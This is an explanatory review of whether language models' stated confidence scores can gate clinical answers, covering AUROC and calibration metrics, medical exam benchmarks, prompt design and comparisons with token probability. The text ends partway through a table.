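# Verbalized confidence as a deferral signal in clinical language models: when it separates right answers from wrong ones and when it fails

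## What verbalized confidence and a deferral gate are, and how they are measured

Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase in a language model's output that indicates how sure the model is of an answer. It is also called stated, expressed or self-reported confidence. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. Readers therefore cannot tell right answers from wrong ones by their tone, but an explicit number might help. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 medical examination questions and, after each answer, used a separate prompt to ask the model to score that answer from 0 to 100.

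A clinical system can use this number in a deferral gate, a rule that accepts an answer when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a clinician, a search tool or another model. With a threshold of 90, the gate accepts an answer of "pulmonary embolism" at confidence 95 but sends "sarcoidosis" at 70 to a physician. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026), a study of such gates on brain scans, describes stated confidence as appealing because it needs no extra pass through the model, requires no access to the model's internals, and is the figure a clinician would see on the screen.

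The gate helps only if correct answers tend to receive higher confidence scores than incorrect ones. This has to be tested, and it is hard to measure because the most widely reported metric for confidence can improve a great deal while the gate gets no better at all.

### Other places to get a confidence value

A gate needs one number per answer, and it works the same way whatever the number's source. The main alternative to asking the model how confident it is is to use token probability. Models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter the model chose can serve as its confidence. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability, the gap between the two most probable options, and the entropy,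 which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the options.

One can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. For an answer $\tilde Y$ and $M$ further samples $\hat Y_1,\dots,\hat Y_M$, the confidence is the matching share:

$$C_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat Y_i=\tilde Y]$$

This works through any text interface but takes $M$ times as much computation. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. It requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

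Unlike all of these, verbalized confidence is a number the model generates as text. It does not have to match the token probabilities. For example, a model may assign option B a probability of 0.6 and then write "95" as its confidence.

### Where the idea comes from

The gate is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His 1970 paper derived an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model of the reject option, in which a classifier may abstain and the aim is to minimize expected loss.

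Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a deferral has a loss of $d$, and the model's answer is right with probability $p$. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the gate should accept it when $p\ge 1-d$. If a deferral is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.9. This rule assumes that $p$ is known, but an answer given with a stated confidence of "90" may not have a 90% chance of being right.

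Work on getting language models to state their confidence in words began in 2022 with *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). The paper trained GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 arithmetic examples. Each example paired an answer from GPT-3 with a confidence equal to the model's actual success rate on that type of problem. On new problems that allowed several right answers, verbalized confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 37.4 for token probability. On multiplication and division, token probability had the lower error, 10.4 against 15.5.

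Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used probabilities to measure confidence. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability of the token "True". They also trained an additional output on the model to predict, before it answered, whether it would get the question right. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

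By 2023 most widely used models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards responses people prefer, and there was some evidence that this stage distorts token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as a number, with no special training. On three sets of factual questions, these numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, often with half the calibration error. Many of the models did not provide token probabilities, however, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten repeated samples per question, and their baseline is therefore close to the agreement measure above.

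Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported less encouraging results. They scored calibration separately from failure prediction, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. When the models were simply asked for a number, GPT-4 did best, but its failure prediction score averaged only 0.627 over eight datasets, where 0.5 is chance. None of these early studies focused on medicine, but the medical results depend on the same two properties.

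### Discrimination, calibration and the measures of a gate

For $n$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

Discrimination is how far correct answers receive higher confidence than incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

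$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, incorrect answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80, 80% are correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

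$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Papers calculate ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, others use ten bins of equal width, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

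$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of which answers are correct. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so a change in the score alone isn't enough to tell which of the two changed.

These quantities describe the signal. For the gate itself, with threshold $\tau$, one wants coverage, the share of all cases whose answers the gate accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among the accepted answers. If $A_\tau$ is the set of accepted answers, those with $c_i\ge\tau$, and $|A_\tau|$ is their number, then

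$$\mathrm{Coverage}(\tau)=\frac{|A_\tau|}{n},\qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=1-\frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{i\in A_\tau} z_i$$

Selective accuracy is one minus the risk. If the gate accepts nothing, the risk has no value. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues combine the two quantities into a single figure, the largest coverage that any threshold can reach while the risk stays within a given error budget, such as 5% or 10%. They choose that threshold after seeing which answers were wrong, which flatters the gate. A result of zero is thus strong evidence against a signal, while a positive result promises nothing about new cases. (Certified thresholds, which come with a statistical bound on future risk, try to close that gap.)

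Six answers are enough to see how all this fits together. Suppose a model gives four correct answers, at confidence 95, 90, 90 and 80, and two wrong ones, at 90 and 70. There are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Against the wrong answer at 70, all four correct answers have the higher confidence, which makes 4 points. Against the wrong answer at 90, the correct answer at 95 wins, the two at 90 tie for half a point each, and the one at 80 loses, which makes 2. The AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. The model offers a designer exactly four gates that accept anything:

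| Threshold | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 70 | 4 | 2 | 6/6 | 1/3 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 in this example accepts more answers and reduces the error rate, because the only answer it adds is correct. A stricter gate is usually safer, but not always. The gate must also accept or defer all three answers at 90 together, so no threshold can separate the wrong one from the two correct ones. This limitation matters in real data because most of the models that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested assigned a single value, such as 0.90, to hundreds of images.

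### Why recalibration cannot repair a gate

The six-answer model is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 85.8 and an accuracy of 66.7%. Subtracting 20 from every confidence value lowers the mean to 65.8. With one bin for each distinct value, ECE improves from 0.275 to 0.208, and the Brier score improves from 0.227 to 0.190.

However, the answers are still in the same order, with the correct ones now at 75, 70, 70 and 60 and the wrong ones at 70 and 50. Each comparison between a correct and a wrong answer therefore has the same result, and the AUROC is still 0.75. A threshold of 70 now accepts the same four answers that a threshold of 90 accepted earlier, one of which is wrong. The other rows of the table also change only in their thresholds.

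Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to the confidence scores doesn't change which combinations of coverage and risk a gate can achieve. Any set of answers with $g(c_i)$ above some threshold is also a set with $c_i$ above some other threshold, and the reverse is true as well. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers the gate accepts, so the same combinations remain available. Shen concludes that calibration gives the scores meaning but doesn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

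Shen's measurements show that calibration can improve greatly while discrimination stays the same. Shen tested eleven small models on general (not medical) questions. One of them, Gemma3-1B, had an ECE of 0.687 on a set of school science questions. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from stated confidence to the probability of being correct, reduced this to 0.030, but the AUROC stayed at 0.516, barely above chance. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function instead, can make a gate worse because each flat step merges distinct confidence levels. In Shen's data, it reduced the average number of levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

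Although the set of available gates stays the same, keeping a fixed threshold can change which answers are accepted. With a threshold of 90, the system accepts four answers before the subtraction and none after it. Calibration still matters because Chow's rule sets the threshold from costs, which only makes sense if a stated 0.9 means nine correct answers in ten. The invariance also holds only for a single transformation applied to every case. A correction that used further information, such as a separate curve for each medical specialty, could change the order of the answers and therefore the available gates.

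Good calibration with no discrimination also occurs in practice. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step on school mathematics problems, answered 93.6% of them correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. The ECE was 0.064, close to ideal, but a gate using those confidence scores could only accept every answer or none. Tian and colleagues note that even a system that guesses at random between two answers has a perfect ECE if it always reports 50% confidence.

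### Base accuracy and the size of the sample

Base accuracy is the share of all cases that a model answers correctly before any gate applies. AUROC does not by itself depend on base accuracy, because each comparison takes one correct and one wrong answer, however many there are of either kind. If each wrong answer in the example occurred five times, the model would have 4 correct and 10 wrong answers. Its base accuracy would be 29%, but its AUROC would still be 0.75. The gate at 90 would then accept 3 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, raising its selective risk from 25% to 62.5%. Gates with the same AUROC can therefore be tolerable or dangerous, and low base accuracy limits what any gate can achieve.

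High accuracy does not guarantee good discrimination either. Gemma3-12B, the largest Gemma model in Shen's study, answered 89.2% of the school science questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509. Accuracy and AUROC often move together in real data, since a harder set of questions may change both, but this link depends on the models and questions and does not follow from the AUROC formula.

Base accuracy does affect how precisely one can estimate AUROC. When confidence carries no information, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

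$$\mathrm{SE}_{0.5}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

The formula comes from the Mann–Whitney rank test, whose statistic is the AUROC multiplied by $n_1 n_0$. For the six answers above it gives 0.27, so an AUROC of 0.75 is less than one standard error from chance. Because $n_1 n_0$ is in the denominator, the smaller group limits the precision. Two hundred questions with 100 correct and 100 wrong answers give a standard error of 0.041. In tests by She and colleagues, the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96.0% of 200 licensing-examination questions correctly, leaving 192 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. The standard error is then 0.10, and an uninformative signal would often give an AUROC anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

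AUROC is also unstable when a model gets almost everything wrong, because few correct answers remain to compare. AUROCs are therefore least reliable for the best models on the easiest tests and the weakest models on the hardest ones, unless the sample is large. The formula is only approximate. Ties make the true value somewhat smaller than the formula gives, and including several images from one patient usually makes it larger, because those images are not independent cases.

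### The four text benchmarks

Most of the evidence on medical text comes from four collections of multiple-choice exam questions, which are convenient because each question has one official answer. Results on these collections measure performance on test items, not how a gate would behave with patients.

MedQA is the oldest. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, using questions from professional medical board examinations. It has 12,723 questions in English, on which the best method tried in the paper scored 36.7%. Confidence studies mostly use the version with four options, whose questions come from the United States licensing examination and often describe a patient. MedQA is now easy for strong models. The five large models She and colleagues compared scored between 87.0% and 96.0%.

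*MedMCQA* (2022) draws more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations in 21 subjects. Like MedQA questions, they have four options, but they are about a quarter as long on average and more often ask for a single fact. Studies use different portions of it. Boie and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 20 specialties, while *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used a test set of 6,150.

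*MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a general benchmark with up to ten answer options per question, compared with four in its predecessor, and more college-level problems that require reasoning. It has no fixed medical subset. She et al. sampled 500 questions from the health and biology categories, some with as few as three options, whereas other researchers count 586 medical questions.

MedXpertQA represents specialist-level questions, which are written to need expert reasoning. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, gathered questions from licensing examinations and from the board examinations of 17 American specialties. The text part has 2,450 test questions with ten options each, so blind guessing scores 10%. To make the set difficult, the researchers used the answers of human test-takers to remove easier questions. They then had eight AI models attempt the rest, and dropped any question that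 one of the more basic models got right in all four of its attempts. Language models rephrased the remaining questions and wrote more wrong options, and licensed physicians reviewed the result. A low score on MedXpertQA therefore partly reflects the selection of questions that earlier models had failed.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) provides a common comparison by running 61 models of very different sizes on three of the four collections. She et al. report results for one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-32B, on a different set of three.

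| Benchmark | Options | Kind of question | Mean score, Warner and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, She and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 4 | US licensing examination | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| MedMCQA | 4 | Indian medical entrance examinations | 65.6% | – |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 3–10 | College-level health and biology | – | 80.8% |
| MedXpertQA, text part | 10 | Licensing and specialty boards, filtered for difficulty | about 24% | 14.8% |

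The averages show which tests are harder, but they understate how well the strongest systems perform. On MedXpertQA, the five large models in the study by She and colleagues scored between 30.5% and 57.5%, far above Qwen2.5-32B's score but far below their own scores on MedQA.

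## How models are asked for a confidence number and what they return

Verbalized confidence has no standard prompt. A designer has to decide whether the model gives its confidence with the answer or separately, and on what scale. These choices can change the number even when the answer stays the same.

### One reply or two

The simplest design gets the answer and the confidence in a single reply. *REHEARSE* (2025), a paper on calibrating stated confidence, uses such a prompt as its baseline. The prompt includes the instruction "Respond with your answer and a confidence score" and a two-line template with "Answer:" and "Confidence:". Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also collected both in a single reply in their study of brain scans.

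The alternative is to ask for confidence in a second call that contains the question and the model's earlier answer. *REHEARSE* uses a short prompt: "Is the above answer correct? Report Yes/No and a confidence (0-100%)." *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer prompt that reprints the question, the options and the model's "previous answer". The model then chooses one of ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

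Asking for confidence in a second call costs more, but it keeps the answer fixed. This matters when comparing prompts, because a request for confidence can change the answer as well as the number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored. A difference in AUROC between two prompts that each request the answer and confidence in one reply may therefore come from differences in the answers.

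The number also depends on whose answer the model is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a second call in which the answer appears as the model's own earlier reply with one in which the user supplies it along with the question. As the title indicates, models are overconfident when the answer is their own, which suggests that presenting it as someone else's could lower the number. This would improve a deferral gate only if confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

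Extracting the number from the reply can also go wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues took the first integer after the word "Confidence" and deferred any reply without a readable option. One of their models, Qwen3.6-27B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. It answered only 66.8% of the images with a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with more than 99% with a limit of 8,192. A gate can thus lose a third of its coverage for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of confidence in conversations, reports a scaling error in an early output file, where confidence values that already ran from 0 to 1 were divided by 100. This raised one ECE from 0.50 to 0.582, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have deferred every case.

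### Before or after the answer

A model can state its confidence before it answers or afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as estimates of two different probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the model's written reasoning and $\hat y$ its answer, with $z=1$ if the answer is correct. Then

$$p_{\text{before}}=P(z=1\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(z=1\mid x,r,\hat y)$$

Suppose a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten. If asked for its confidence before answering, it should ideally say 60% every time. If asked after answering, it should report higher confidence in the six correct attempts than in the four wrong ones.

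In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 1,800 questions per subject area, confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated and more predictive of correctness than confidence stated before it in nearly all settings. The gains were generally modest and largest in mathematics. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained models to state the number first and found AUROCs broadly comparable to those of methods that ask afterwards. The confidence was available after about 10 tokens instead of hundreds or thousands. Asking first therefore suits a system that sends hard questions elsewhere before generating an answer. Deciding whether to show a clinician a particular diagnosis requires the probability that this diagnosis is right, which the later number estimates.

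### Scale, wording and written reasoning

Most prompts ask for a number from 0 to 100, although some use 0 to 1, 0 to 10, 1 to 5 or words. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and the noun, asking for the "probability", "confidence" or "certainty" that an answer is correct. Verbalized confidence was not very robust to these changes, though it was more stable in larger models. *Look It Up* (2025) put 100 questions to two strong models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, using two equivalent instructions. Rewording had a limited effect, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of confidence scores. Even with a correlation this high, editing the prompt could move answers near a threshold across it.

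A coarse scale limits the gate directly: five levels allow at most five thresholds, and ten phrases allow ten. In practice this costs little, because models use few of the 101 numbers available to them anyway. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the ten phrases with a scale of 0 to 100 in four models and two general question sets. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 for the phrases and from 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers, so neither scale had a clear advantage. The numeric scale did fail completely in one case. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, while its choice of phrases still varied enough to analyse. (Top-of-scale answers from the newest models are a larger problem, which a later section covers.)

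*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested image-reading models on three sets of medical questions and found that having them reason step by step before stating their confidence had little or no benefit for calibration. Most variations on the plain request for a number failed to improve calibration, and they often made it worse. The exception was top-k prompting, in which the model lists several candidate answers with a probability for each. On open-ended questions, it reduced the mid-sized models' average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.356. Platt scaling, applied afterwards to the plain numbers, reduced it to 0.042. Designers who only want better calibration can therefore get it more easily by rescaling the numbers than by rewriting the prompt.

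The best prompt also depends on the data, so a prompt that works on one set of cases needs retesting on the next. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to produce a diagnosis without answer options, using synthetic patients, real doctor–patient dialogues or cases from MedQA. The methods tested were a plain request for confidence, step-by-step reasoning, top-k prompting and the probability of the token "True", which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. Some of these methods did well on the synthetic patients and the dialogues, but on the MedQA cases they were markedly weaker than token probability and agreement between repeated answers.

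### Round numbers and tied cases

Whatever the prompt, models tend to return a few round numbers near the top of the scale. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé examined this on four non-medical tasks in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. On SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its answers had a confidence of 95. Across the four tasks, the five most common values accounted for 92% of its answers on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, as did both models on a scale of 0 to 9. Medical images produce similar ties, such as the hundreds of brain scans with the same confidence value in the data of Sabbaghziarani and colleagues.

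Ties restrict coverage. If a model uses $K$ distinct values $v_1>v_2>\dots>v_K$, and $w_j$ is the share of answers at value $v_j$, then the only coverages a gate can reach, apart from zero, are

$$w_1,\quad w_1+w_2,\quad \dots,\quad w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K=1$$

Each step down the list adds a whole group of tied answers. On SST-2, one threshold rejected 205 answers (23.6%), and 97.9% of the accepted answers were correct. Reaching 98% required the next threshold, which rejected 345 answers (39.7%) and raised accuracy to 98.7%. The additional 140 rejected answers all had the same stated confidence. Judging from these percentages, about seven of them were wrong, so the gate had to defer about 133 correct answers to catch those errors.

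More than half of all answers have a confidence score of 95, and the only higher score is 98, so a threshold stricter than the one with 60.3% coverage could accept at most about a tenth of the answers. In a clinic with a similar distribution, staff could not choose a threshold to match the number of cases they have time to review. They could accept a random subset of the answers tied at one score, but then chance would decide which patients' cases a clinician sees.

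AUROC does not show this problem because it gives each tie half a point, which is the average result of putting the tied answers in random order. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead used AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve plots the accuracy of the accepted answers at every rejection rate, so a larger area is better. For signals with many ties, the area depends heavily on how the curve is drawn between the available thresholds. Straight lines, unlike steps, give credit for gates that no available threshold provides. Agreement among four repeated answers ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. Readers comparing these areas across papers need to know which version each paper used.

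### Weighting the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to break the ties. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit that could have appeared in each position. Their method replaces the written number with an average over those digits:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

For example, suppose a model states a confidence of 95 for each of two answers. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. The second has the same units probabilities, but its tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, so its weighted confidence is 89.5 + 4 = 93.5. A threshold of 92 on the weighted confidence separates the two answers.

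The results below are averages over the four tasks for Qwen3-32B, with steps used for AUARC. Cost is relative to asking for the answer alone.

| Confidence signal | AUROC | AUARC | Share at the five most common values | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0% | 1.0× |
| One stated number | 0.661 | 0.713 | 92% | 1.7× |
| Two guesses, each with a probability | 0.689 | 0.731 | 93% | 2.3× |
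| Average of four stated numbers | 0.678 | 0.734 | 45% | 6.8× |
| Stated number with weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1% | 1.7× |

Weighting the digits raised AUARC by 2.3 points over the plain number but AUROC by only 0.9, so most of the improvement seems to come from the extra thresholds rather than better discrimination. The extra thresholds still helped on SST-2, where the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630 and the gate could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

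The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the units digit depends on the tens digit the model has just written. It requires each digit to be a separate token, and as written it cannot represent a confidence of 100. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not return. Designers often choose verbalized confidence for that reason.

### Whether models act on their confidence

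One way to investigate what a confidence number measures is to test whether it predicts what the model does later. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 general-knowledge questions and required them to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions, and obtained verbalized confidence with the ten-phrase second call. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

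GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it could not abstain. When it could, it abstained on 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, a gain of 5.4 percentage points.

The table compares the two confidence signals, both collected before the models could abstain. The last two columns show how much each signal adds to a statistical model of abstention that already includes the other signal, question difficulty and other controls. These gains are measured in pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit on which 0 means no improvement over a constant prediction.

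| Model | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token | Correlation of the two | Added by verbalized | Added by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.373 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.316 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.410 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.434 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Verbalized confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four models, but it improved the prediction of abstention in all of them. For Gemma, it added about twice as much as token probability did, and for Qwen, slightly more than token probability did. The two signals had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, which is too low for them to be versions of the same measurement.

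The causal claim in the paper's title rests on a further experiment with Gemma 3 27B. The researchers compared the model's internal activations on questions with high and low token confidence, then added or subtracted the difference while the model was answering. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal influences abstention. But the researchers built the intervention from token confidence, so the experiment does not establish that the verbalized number also influences abstention.

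They also told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, which puts the deferral rule in the prompt. The models followed the instruction only loosely. Ideally, a model with 80% token confidence would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed threshold is 80%. GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of about 46%, so it abstained far too often. DeepSeek was close to the ideal, at about 76%. A designer who wants a particular threshold should therefore apply it in code, outside the model.

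### Commitment or correctness

Kumaran and colleagues interpret verbalized confidence as a separate evaluation of the answer, which may draw on information that the token probabilities lack. They suggest this evaluation could reflect an ability to detect errors and help make systems more reliable. If so, a system that used both signals to decide when to defer should catch more errors than one that used token probability alone.

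In his later paper, Kumaran argues that verbalized confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. He again had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only afterwards asked whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". For each signal he calculated

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

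A positive value means the signal predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Over eight combinations of model and question set, the median was +0.13 for the ten phrases, +0.018 for token probability, and +0.20 for stated numbers. The median for stated numbers leaves out one combination in which nearly all of them were 100.

If a model simply abstains whenever its confidence is low, confidence will predict abstention very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of verbalized confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to the answer, but its relation to correctness fell to near chance. If verbalized confidence had contained much evidence about errors that token probability misses, the remainder should still have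 separated right answers from wrong ones.

This result gives less reason to expect better error detection, at least for these models and questions. When Kumaran used all the signals together to predict correctness, the verbalized ones uniquely accounted for a median of only about 2% of the explained variance. Four reasoning models showed the same dissociation on four question sets. Commitment is still related to correctness, however. In every combination of the main experiment, models abstained 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. A threshold on verbalized confidence therefore still catches some errors, but it may do so largely by finding answers that the model would have withdrawn.

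None of these experiments used clinical cases. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues relate Kumaran's conclusion to their own results on brain scans, but they did not ask their models to commit or abstain.

Token probability can also lose its advantage over verbalized confidence. In *Not One Belief*, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.564 after a model's first answer, compared with about 0.85 for the answer's probability. The stated numbers were also too low, averaging 0.28 when 59% of the answers were correct. After a user tried to persuade the model to change its answer, the AUROC of verbalized confidence rose to 0.729 and that of the answer's probability fell to 0.630. The AUROC of a probe of the model's activations also fell, from 0.848 to 0.649, because the probe now tracked the answer the model kept rather than the correct one. A signal chosen for its performance on single questions may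 therefore be the wrong choice once a clinician starts to argue with the model.

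## How well it separates right from wrong answers on medical examination questions

On medical examination questions, models usually state somewhat higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference is rarely large enough to base deferral on. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,522 MedQA questions on nine models. Each model gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single reply, and the researchers also recorded the token probability of the answer letter. They could therefore test only models whose interfaces returned token probabilities, which excluded Claude and Gemini. They ran the main tests in May and June 2024, so the results are a baseline from models now several generations old.

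The last two columns of the table describe a gate for each model and signal. The gate's threshold maximizes the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Model | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token | Correct / wrong accepted, verbalized | Correct / wrong accepted, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 66% / 26% | 79% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 70% / 51% | 71% / 17% |
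| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 40% / 24% | 62% / 26% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 90% / 72% | 66% / 10% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 80% / 68% | 67% / 27% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 76% / 63% | 64% / 29% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 17% / 10% | 60% / 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 95% / 91% | 66% / 37% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 55% / 52% | 44% / 12% |

AUROC ranges from 0.51 to 0.70 for verbalized confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, with a range of 0.52 to 0.68 for verbalized confidence and a minimum of 0.71 for token probability. In both versions, token probability has a much higher AUROC for every model.

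The stated confidence values varied little. They were multiples of 5, nearly always above 80, and typical values ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5. Token probabilities were also mostly high, but when an answer was wrong, the model had often spread the probability over several options. Both signals separated right from wrong answers better in the more accurate models, which a later section examines.

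Token probability kept its lead on examination questions from India, mainland China, Taiwan and France, but its AUROC on the mainland Chinese questions was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found a similar difference between languages. When a Qwen model answered only the 20% of questions with the clearest option probabilities, its error rate was 9.8% in English and 35.4% in Arabic. The English and Arabic question sets were different, so language may not be the cause.

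### The same results as a gate on 1,000 questions

The shares in the table, unlike an AUROC, can show how many errors would get past a gate and how many cases a clinician would have to read. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so it would get 890 of 1,000 questions right and 110 wrong. At its verbalized confidence threshold of 92, the gate accepts 66% of the correct answers (587) and 26% of the wrong ones (29). It therefore accepts 616 answers, of which 29 are wrong, and defers 384, of which 81 are wrong.

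The next table repeats the calculation for GPT-4o's token probability and for GPT-3.5, which was right about 60% of the time.

| Model and signal | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate | Deferred | Wrong among deferred |
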